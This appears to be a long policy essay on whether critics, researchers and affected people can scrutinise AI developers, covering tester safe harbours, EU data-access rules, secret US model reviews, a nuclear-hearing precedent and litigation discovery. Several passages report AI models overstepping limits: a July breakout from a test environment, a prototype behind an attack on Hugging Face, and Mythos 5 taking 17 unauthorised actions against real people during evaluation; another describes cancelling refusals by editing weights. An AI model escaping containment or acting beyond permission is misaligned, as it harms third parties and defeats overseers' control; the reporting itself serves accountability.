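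The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. Under the legal half, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive the terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith. Under the technical half, which covers accounts, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers. It would also offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore accounts that it had closed wrongly. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service.

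These promises would cover only civil claims. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even for a test, and no company can waive criminal liability.

The paper's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. This makes a promise nearly worthless to a critic, because the company can withdraw it as soon as she finds something embarrassing.

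OpenAI extended its own safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, but in February 2025 Stanford HAI reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) lists the text's commitments. IBM (2025), which also trains models, has the older kind of policy, which covers only security research. The table's entries for Meta and for Anthropic's safe harbour describe their 2024 policies.

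| Policy | Testing it covers | What the tester must do | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal (2024) | Any unwanted behaviour of the model, including what the usage policy forbids | Report promptly, usually wait 90 days before publishing details, avoid harm to users | No lawsuits, a waiver of the terms, protection for her account, an appeal |
| HackerOne's standard (2026) | Good-faith AI research on systems that the adopting company owns or controls | Disclose responsibly | No lawsuits, limited exemption from the terms, support if others sue |
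| OpenAI | Security flaws and academic research on model safety, with unclear limits | Act in good faith and disclose responsibly | A safe harbour for research within the policy |
| Anthropic | Security flaws; a ban on cruelty to models, in force since November 2026, exempts "model testing and research" | Follow the disclosure policy | A safe harbour, with Anthropic judging good faith |
| Meta | Security flaws | Follow the disclosure policy | A safe harbour, with Meta judging good faith |
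| IBM (2025) | Security flaws | Avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety | Protection for good-faith security research |

The exemption for testers in Anthropic's new rule, which Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes in full, covers only the ban on cruelty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can still close a customer's account for trying to get round a model's safeguards.

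HackerOne's standard is the best text available, and it handles disputes about good faith more fairly. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance for security research, the two sides look to common best practice when they disagree. But its listed commitments mostly concern lawsuits, and a critic is much more likely to lose her account than to be sued. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits vouch for testers, so that the developer would not pick its own critics. This would help an academic more than an artist without an institution. Even the vouching institution would need to know a good deal of virology to judge a case like Anthropic's.

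### When companies went after their critics

Social media companies faced the question of outside testing before AI developers did. New York University's Ad Observatory project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. Because Facebook controlled the accounts, it did not need to sue. The company cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but within days a senior official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

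In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over studies that had found more antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech on the platform after Elon Musk bought it. X accused the group of improperly accessing its data and scaring away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X mostly wanted compensation for lost advertising, and the judge would not let it recover losses caused by criticism by calling the claim a breach of contract. X said it would appeal. The ruling should reassure anyone who publishes an unflattering test of a chatbot, but the group still had to defend itself for eight months.

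In 2025, OpenAI demanded documents from critics without bringing any claim against them. It could do this because Musk was suing the company, and each side in a lawsuit can use subpoenas to demand documents even from people who aren't part of it. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that in early August OpenAI served two subpoenas on the non-profit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Later that month a man brought another to Tyler Johnston's home. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identifies Johnston as the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI.

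The subpoena to Encode sought documents on any part Musk had played in founding it, and its communications with him and with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin said no such documents existed. He also said that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, the state's transparency law, and he accused the company of intimidation.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected this accusation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his explanation that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the dispute, and OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Kwon added that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin, that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena is standard, and that the company had not opposed SB 53.

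OpenAI's explanation is partly fair. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and a litigant may reasonably ask whether an opponent is paying for the briefs against it. It's much harder to see how lobbying on a state transparency bill relates to Musk's lawsuit. The explanation is also weaker for The Midas Project, which, as far as the public could see, had only written about OpenAI. Whatever OpenAI intended, a one-person organisation now knows that publishing a critical report may lead to a subpoena.

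### Europe's right to ask for data

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers demand data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Non-profit researchers can use Article 40(12) to get information that is already public on the service. Only "vetted" researchers studying systemic risks can use Article 40(4) to get non-public company data. Under the Act, these risks include harm to minors and to mental well-being.

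According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator, an application for non-public data runs like this:

1. The researcher checks that she qualifies. She needs a post at a university or another research organisation, which can include a civil-society group that does scientific research, and she must be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding.
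2. She applies through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. She describes the data, why she needs them and how she will protect them.
3. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" on her behalf, with a date and conditions for access.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
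5. She receives the data or works on them in a secure environment, and publishes her results free of charge. She may not show the data to anyone outside the application, including the peer reviewers of her article.

The company's trade secrets objection is weaker here than under most contracts that embedded assessors sign. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that commercial considerations should lead to stricter conditions of access, not automatic refusal. The regulator also decides whether the objection holds, whereas at OpenAI, the company decides.

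Getting access to platform data is difficult. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They were experienced applicants, and two of their team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven conditions. They could not prove that they were university researchers because their documents weren't in one of the Irish authority's official languages. They advise applicants to treat the application as a legal proceeding and involve their university's lawyers from the start.

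The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications for data access by 19 May, some of them on AI features. One is from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which wants to know how many people still visit websites after reading the AI summaries in Google Search. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a set of notes from a conference on 16 September, that regulators had not approved any applications.

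Researchers have gained more through the public-data route, though it took a legal fight. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, report that X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests, which contributed to a €120 million fine from the Commission in December 2025. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give a non-profit access to public data before the Hungarian elections, and confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. In its decision on X, the Commission also found that a platform can't use its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping (automatically copying) public data, and that these researchers don't need prior permission. The German article *Digital Services Act* sets out this reasoning. X's terms must now state that such researchers may scrape (Samuel, 2026,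 *X's Data Access Remedies*).

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated its first chatbot under these rules, ChatGPT. It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because about 159 million people in the EU use its search function. Most people use ChatGPT to chat, however, and a chat need not involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is open. If the chat function does count as a related system, a vetted researcher could ask for figures on how ChatGPT responds to users who mention suicide. Otherwise, she may get little beyond data on how it finds and ranks its sources.

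The duties start in January 2027, so even a perfect application filed in the first week would probably not get an answer until late April. The public route will offer less than it does on X, because conversations with a chatbot are private and there is little to scrape. The Commission's ruling on scraping also doesn't give anyone a right to jailbreak a model. Claude had not been designated as of mid-September, so Anthropic's critics can't use Article 40.

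### Models she can download

A critic who downloads a model and runs it on her own computer has no account for the developer to suspend. She can send the model 10,000 hacking requests, examine its internal workings and retrain it, and nobody can replace it with a newer version during her tests. Longpre and colleagues found that testers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. The model's licence can still restrict her. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended the user's rights if she used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

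In October 2026 the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of more than 130 downloadable and closed models, using hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed, meaning they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Downloadable and closed models scored about the same. But anyone with a model's weights can find the patterns behind its refusals and cancel them, and every model altered this way failed. One small Llama model's score fell from 97 to about 3. The test measured only whether a model gave an answer, so the scores don't show whether a terrorist could have used it.

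The critic could test a downloaded model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, but she would not learn whether staff knew this before release, which tests they left out of the system card, or who approved the launch. She also couldn't test the filters and monitors that a company runs around the version it hosts, and she would have no access to internal models, such as the prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

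## Who is admitted to government reviews and hearings?

Governments mostly admit the developers. American officials review the most capable models before release under a framework they have shown to selected companies but refuse to publish. In Canada, after a mass shooting, a government institute had to negotiate with OpenAI over what the institute could see. Apart from a trial, a coroner's inquest is the only public hearing in either country where a bereaved family might question OpenAI about its safety decisions.

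Hearings are rare because AI developers don't need a licence. An agency that grants licences has to decide on applications, and legislators can give outsiders a right to be heard before it decides. American AI developers don't have to apply. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. It states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, and that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A critic who wants to contest a model's release therefore has no proceeding to join.

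### The hearing that nuclear law guarantees

Under the traditional procedure, American nuclear plants need a construction permit and then an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to hold a hearing before granting the operating licence if someone whose interests the plant may affect asks for one. People who live nearby can then submit their own evidence and challenge the company's evidence.

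In 1982 the Commission tried to remove the results of emergency drills from the hearing. It had begun to require evacuation and emergency plans after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the emergency response outside the plant was close to chaos. It also required a full-scale drill in the year before a plant reached full power. The Commission decided that the drill should take place late, when it would be most realistic, and that holding the hearing open until then was impractical. Its staff would still check the results before any licence was issued, but neighbours could no longer dispute them at the hearing.

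The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit, sued, and in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), two of three D.C. Circuit judges struck down the change. They held that the Commission had wide freedom to decide what mattered to a licence, but once it relied on the drills, it could not exclude them from the hearing. A hearing must cover every material factor raised by the person who requested it.

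The Commission also argued that a drill was a test, and American law does not require formal hearings for decisions that rest solely on tests or inspections. The judges replied that this exemption was meant for an inspector who decides on the spot from what he has seen. The Commission would be weighing reports from its own staff, another federal agency, the company and local officials, who might contradict one another. The same distinction would suit AI. Counting that a model refused 194 of 200 hacking requests is a test, but deciding whether the six failures make it too dangerous to release requires weighing conflicting evidence.

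If Congress copied section 189(a) for AI, a hospital that feared an attack could ask for a hearing before the model in that hypothetical case was released. It could question the developer about the six failures and the omitted tests, and bring its own expert. The agency could not simply accept the developer's claim of high resistance after a private briefing. A licensing requirement alone would not give outsiders these rights. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, they would get a hearing only if Congress wrote one into the law.

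Even the right to a nuclear hearing has limits. The 1984 judges allowed the Commission to dismiss complaints about minor mishaps on the day of a drill and to hear only claims, backed by specific facts, that the plan was fundamentally flawed. They also distinguished an earlier Massachusetts case, in which the Commission had ordered a badly managed plant to write a safety plan and the state's Attorney General wanted a hearing on whether the plan was adequate. He lost because the proceeding covered only the order to write one. An agency can therefore lawfully exclude people by limiting what a proceeding covers.

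Later judges read the 1984 ruling cautiously. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1990), the D.C. Circuit observed that the Act does not say how the Commission must run a hearing. In 1992 the same court took the 1984 ruling to mean only that the Commission can't bar all parties from ever raising an issue it agrees is material. The Commission has now tightened its procedure again for cases it announces from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes strict deadlines for finishing hearings and lighter disclosure duties, including the end of the hearing file that staff used to provide.

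Delay is the main argument against such hearings. The Commission and its predecessor complained to Congress about it in 1961 and again in 1982, and the dissenting judge in 1984 thought the majority had ignored the cost of holding up a plant that was nearly ready to run. Congress made some concessions each time but kept the hearing. A 1961 staff report argued that companies and regulators who must prepare for a public hearing may notice problems they had missed. But complex nuclear cases usually run on an 18-month schedule, while AI developers release new models every few weeks or months, so copying the nuclear procedure exactly would stop most releases. A short hearing on one or two disputed claims, like the supplementary hearing the judges suggested for the drills, would be more realistic.

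### The White House framework

Under the June order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to anyone else. It can also help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

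The order classified the test but not the framework, so lawmakers and others expected to read the framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official as saying that unclassified documents were not necessarily ones "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

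The next day officials went through the text with a group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Neither article mentions an independent evaluator or a civil-society group.

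The public knows about the framework only through people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies review each model in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses the model.

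Officials also asked to receive models as close to release as possible. This makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will get, but it leaves little time to make changes. The tests could also miss models that only staff use, such as the prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

The scheme is voluntary, but a developer might not feel free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that wants the framework published, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that public access stopped worldwide. The government restored Mythos 5 first for unnamed trusted partners and lifted the controls on 30 June. Export controls are a far stronger power than anything in the June order, and outsiders could not take part in the decision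 to use them either, since export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on hearings. Two months later OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

### Objections from left and right

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree on regulation. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages for security, but said the government had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the reviews. They also argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress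 needed to see the framework before writing a law on the same subject.

The competition argument has some support from industry. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Excluding open models could spare a small developer the review, but it could also put the developer at a disadvantage, because customers may come to prefer models that the government has looked at.

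Protect Democracy's objection matters most for safety. After the July breakout, outside evaluators and other companies were trying to work out how to detect a model that escapes its test environment. They can't tell whether the government's review covers this, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap because they assume officials have covered it. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, making the similar point that a bank's outside auditors have to know how regulators define a violation.

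Other critics worry about favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of a record of using its regulatory powers to play companies off against one another. Because the criteria are unpublished, a company that failed to become a trusted partner could not tell whether it had fallen short on security or annoyed someone. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if they feared that a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off their access.

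The administration's public explanation has been thin. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, it says that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests touching on national security could contain classified information. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* argues more persuasively than officials have that a published framework could show a hostile government what reviewers do and don't check. But officials could withhold the test questions and still publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and how a company qualifies as a partner. The coalition asked for little beyond these facts, which would be of little use to an attacker.

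The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the testing agreements the US standards agency NIST made with Anthropic and OpenAI before this framework did not provide for public transparency either.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several others, including Microsoft's chief executive, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

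The Accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models with internal controls, assigns an internal team to check those controls, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints the passage on outsiders, which calls for "independent assessments" of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method.

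The outside auditor reports to the board committee. The published terms don't require a company to show the report to officials or the public, and they don't define what makes an auditor independent. A developer could therefore satisfy the Accord by hiring a consultancy that it has other business with and keeping the report private. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

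### Asking for the records

Anyone who can't join a federal agency's review can still request its records under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if only part of a document is exempt, it must release the rest. Requesters can ask for a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, as Protect Democracy (2026) did in its 7 August request for the framework.

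Four agencies had produced nothing by 1 September, when the group sued. It said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for access and the legal basis, not classified material. Later that month it narrowed the request. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the White House's cyber office declined to produce the key documents. The office said the agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and could not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the list.

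| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; secrecy under a 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; secrecy under the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

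The government's case for withholding looks weakest on the framework itself. The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. The withheld text is dated 31 July, and three days later a White House official explained why the administration would not publish a document that was unclassified. Either the official was mistaken or somebody classified it afterwards, and a judge will probably want to know which. The exemption for privileged communications covers discussion inside the government, but officials had gone through this document with several companies. The 2015 law protects cyber-threat information that companies share with agencies, and the rules of a review don't seem to be that kind of information.

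The case for withholding the emails is stronger. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists that the AI companies had submitted, and customer lists are ordinary commercial secrets. Releasing the names might also tell attackers which utilities and banks have early access to a powerful hacking model. Releasing the selection criteria would reveal much less, but the list of records doesn't describe any that set them out. It also contains no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI companies can join, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

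Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. Protect Democracy had asked for speed because every new model goes through the review while the public waits, and even if it won in 2027, officials would already have applied the rules to several releases before the public saw them. The Act also covers only agencies' records, so if officials look at test logs on a developer's computers and take no copies, there may be nothing to request.

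### Open meetings and their limits

When the government sets up an advisory group that includes outsiders, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires the group to announce its meetings, open them to the public, publish its papers and have a balanced membership. Members of the public may also submit statements.

A privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), used both laws against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had created the commission in 2018 to advise on AI and defence, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. It met in private. EPIC asked for its records and for access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019. That December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could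 not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, so the commission had to open its meetings and publish its papers.

EPIC won its legal argument, and the commission held its later full meetings in public. By June 2020, however, the commission had sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations, both prepared in private. The ruling let the public see some of the last nine months of work before the final report in March 2021. It did not give EPIC a seat on the commission or any say in its advice.

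A similar dispute is now before another judge in Washington. In September the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, commissioned Project Meridian, which Elon Musk helps lead, to recommend military technologies. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, claiming that the project had ignored the rules on open meetings, records and membership. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon and its contractor to preserve the project's messages, drafts and recordings, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not yet decided whether the Act applies.

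The Act would do much less for someone who wants to join a review of a model. It covers groups that give advice, whereas officials who test a model for 30 days are doing the government's own work. It exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees, and courts have generally not applied it where officials consult people individually without seeking the group's collective advice. The White House could probably say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each commented on the draft framework separately. Even a committee covered by the Act may close a meeting to discuss classified matters or trade secrets, which would make up much of any serious discussion of a frontier model.

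When Trump signed the Accord, he said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, and the Act could apply to it. If he appoints company executives to give him collective advice, critics would have a good claim to watch the committee's meetings, and to object if every outside member came from a developer. They would have neither claim if he appoints only officials.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

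On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her, and staff who reviewed the case decided not to tell the police. The company banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrying conversations, but she opened a second account.

After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI also promised to provide a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, set up a direct contact with the federal police and re-examine cases it had previously flagged.

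On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he said in CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Twenty days later he was more cautious, saying that the institute was still working out what it would get from the company, including sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*).

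Solomon particularly wanted to understand OpenAI's "enforcement threshold", the point at which staff report a user to the police. This was the most important question in the case. An inspector with legal powers could have demanded the policy and the staff's notes on the shooter's account, but Solomon's institute had to bargain for them. He also said the government must see what OpenAI provided before it could regulate, so the company had some influence over the evidence ministers would use to decide whether to regulate it.

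Solomon had asked for advice to his own office, and in those weeks he did not promise to publish the institute's report. He also did not describe any role for the victims' families. OpenAI agreed to consider how Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing could help it review dangerous cases. But the families would want to know about a decision it had already made, including who read the shooter's conversations, what the reviewers wrote and whether anyone argued for calling the police.

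British Columbia's chief coroner announced on 3 March that an inquest into the shootings would consider the role of AI. At an inquest, a jury hears witnesses in public, and the coroner can let people with a real interest in the case, such as relatives, take part and question witnesses. The jury can recommend changes, for instance to the rule on reporting users to the police, but cannot find anyone legally responsible. Whether it hears from the staff who made the decision may depend on OpenAI, because a provincial coroner would struggle to compel witnesses who live in California. The province's Attorney General, Niki Sharma, said she hoped the company would take part and share what it knew.

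### A refusal in London

Britain's AI Security Institute also needs developers' agreement to test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. The article does not give Anthropic's reason for declining.

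The American framework may be part of the explanation. Under the June order, a developer gives the US government access before any other trusted partner, and in August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a partner. A company that had just lost two products to export controls for more than two weeks would be careful about sending an unreleased model abroad. The institute's previous test may also be a reason. In July, while the institute was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and key safeguards off, the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic has not confirmed either explanation.

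On the day of Semafor's report, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had investigated the incidents at OpenAI, presumably METR. The company let in a private evaluator on terms it had negotiated but turned away a public one. The British government could not require access, but the European Commission could have done so under the AI Act.

### Who drafted the European code?

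The Commission invites civil society to help write rules, but it has not given everyone equal access. When it organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from autumn 2024, it appointed independent experts to lead the work and admitted nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, campaigners and rights holders. It also invited the companies the Code was written for to separate workshops with these experts. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while most other participants were limited to crowded online meetings and written comments.

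The Commission had announced the separate workshops openly. It had reason to hold them, because developers know which tests are feasible and a voluntary code that they all rejected would have achieved little. But the developers were also negotiating their own obligations, including how often they must let outside evaluators in. Campaigners who had only submitted written comments could not respond when a developer claimed in a workshop that a duty was unworkable. The developers did not get everything they wanted, since the final Code still requires outside evaluation. The workshops may have contributed to the two exceptions to that requirement, though the imbalance in access doesn't prove it. Published minutes would have let the other participants check.

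## What evidence can people who sue a developer obtain?

People who sue an AI developer can get records that no assessor or critic can demand, such as test results, staff messages and sworn testimony from executives. In one case, a court made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. But a plaintiff can usually get this evidence only if her claim survives the developer's attempt to have it dismissed. Even then, she can request only evidence relevant to that claim, and a protective order will usually stop her from sharing it with outsiders. Most cases settle before a trial could make the evidence public.

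### Getting past the motion to dismiss

Suppose a 16-year-old boy dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents sue the developer in a federal court in California. Before release, the developer's staff had simulated 500 conversations with a distressed teenager. In the 300 short ones, the model almost always suggested a crisis line, but in 60 of the 200 long ones, it went along with the user's plans. The developer reported only the result for short conversations in its system card. The parents have never heard of these tests and have only the chats on their son's phone.

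The developer will probably start with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes for now that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. The parents have to write the complaint without the developer's records, so their lawyers mark their guesses "on information and belief". WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* quotes an example from one of thirty suits filed by people who were at the school in Tumbler Ridge. A teacher alleges that OpenAI's investigators urged the company to call the police about the shooter, and that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The teacher could use discovery to get internal messages from June 2025, which would probably settle the point.

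Chatbot developers can make several arguments for dismissing a lawsuit. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", because the law on defective products doesn't cover services. Developers can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment's protection of speech.

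These arguments have had little success so far. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her case go ahead. Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* quotes Conway's remark that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Conway treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Lawyers disagree about how much her ruling settled, and no appeals court reviewed it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in a similar case about social media, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube in June 2026 because the harm came from the product's design and not its content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

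A family in a California state court would face much the same steps, possibly alongside other families. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the suits that one San Francisco court is handling together. At least five concern the deaths of users aged 16 to 48. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, expects its October suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, to join them. Coordination helps with evidence because a single judge can decide what OpenAI must produce for all the plaintiffs.

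### The request and the objections

Once the lawyers have met to plan the case, the parents can send their request, though some judges delay discovery until they rule on the motion to dismiss. The parents ask for every pre-release test of how the model responds to users who mention suicide. They also ask for the transcripts, the scores, staff messages about the results, and the record of who approved the release. The developer has 30 days to respond.

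Its lawyers will probably object that much of this is irrelevant. Under the federal rules, as Mondaq's *Litigation Minute* explains, each side can get material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. If the parents also asked for the hacking tests, a judge would probably refuse. This differs greatly from an audit, because a family suing over a suicide has no right to look for other problems.

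The developer may also object that the request is too much work, and this sometimes succeeds. In the copyright litigation between the New York Times and OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the newspaper hand over material from its own internal AI tools. The material had little to do with the dispute, and reviewing its roughly 80,000 entries would have taken over 1,300 hours. The 500 test conversations are much easier to produce. Staff messages take longer to find, so the two sides would normally negotiate which employees and search terms to include. The judge also has to consider which side has better access to the information, and here the developer has all of it.

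Trade secrecy protects a developer less in court than in a contract with an outside assessor. A judge can forbid disclosure of a trade secret, but will more often order the company to hand it over under restrictions on who may see it.

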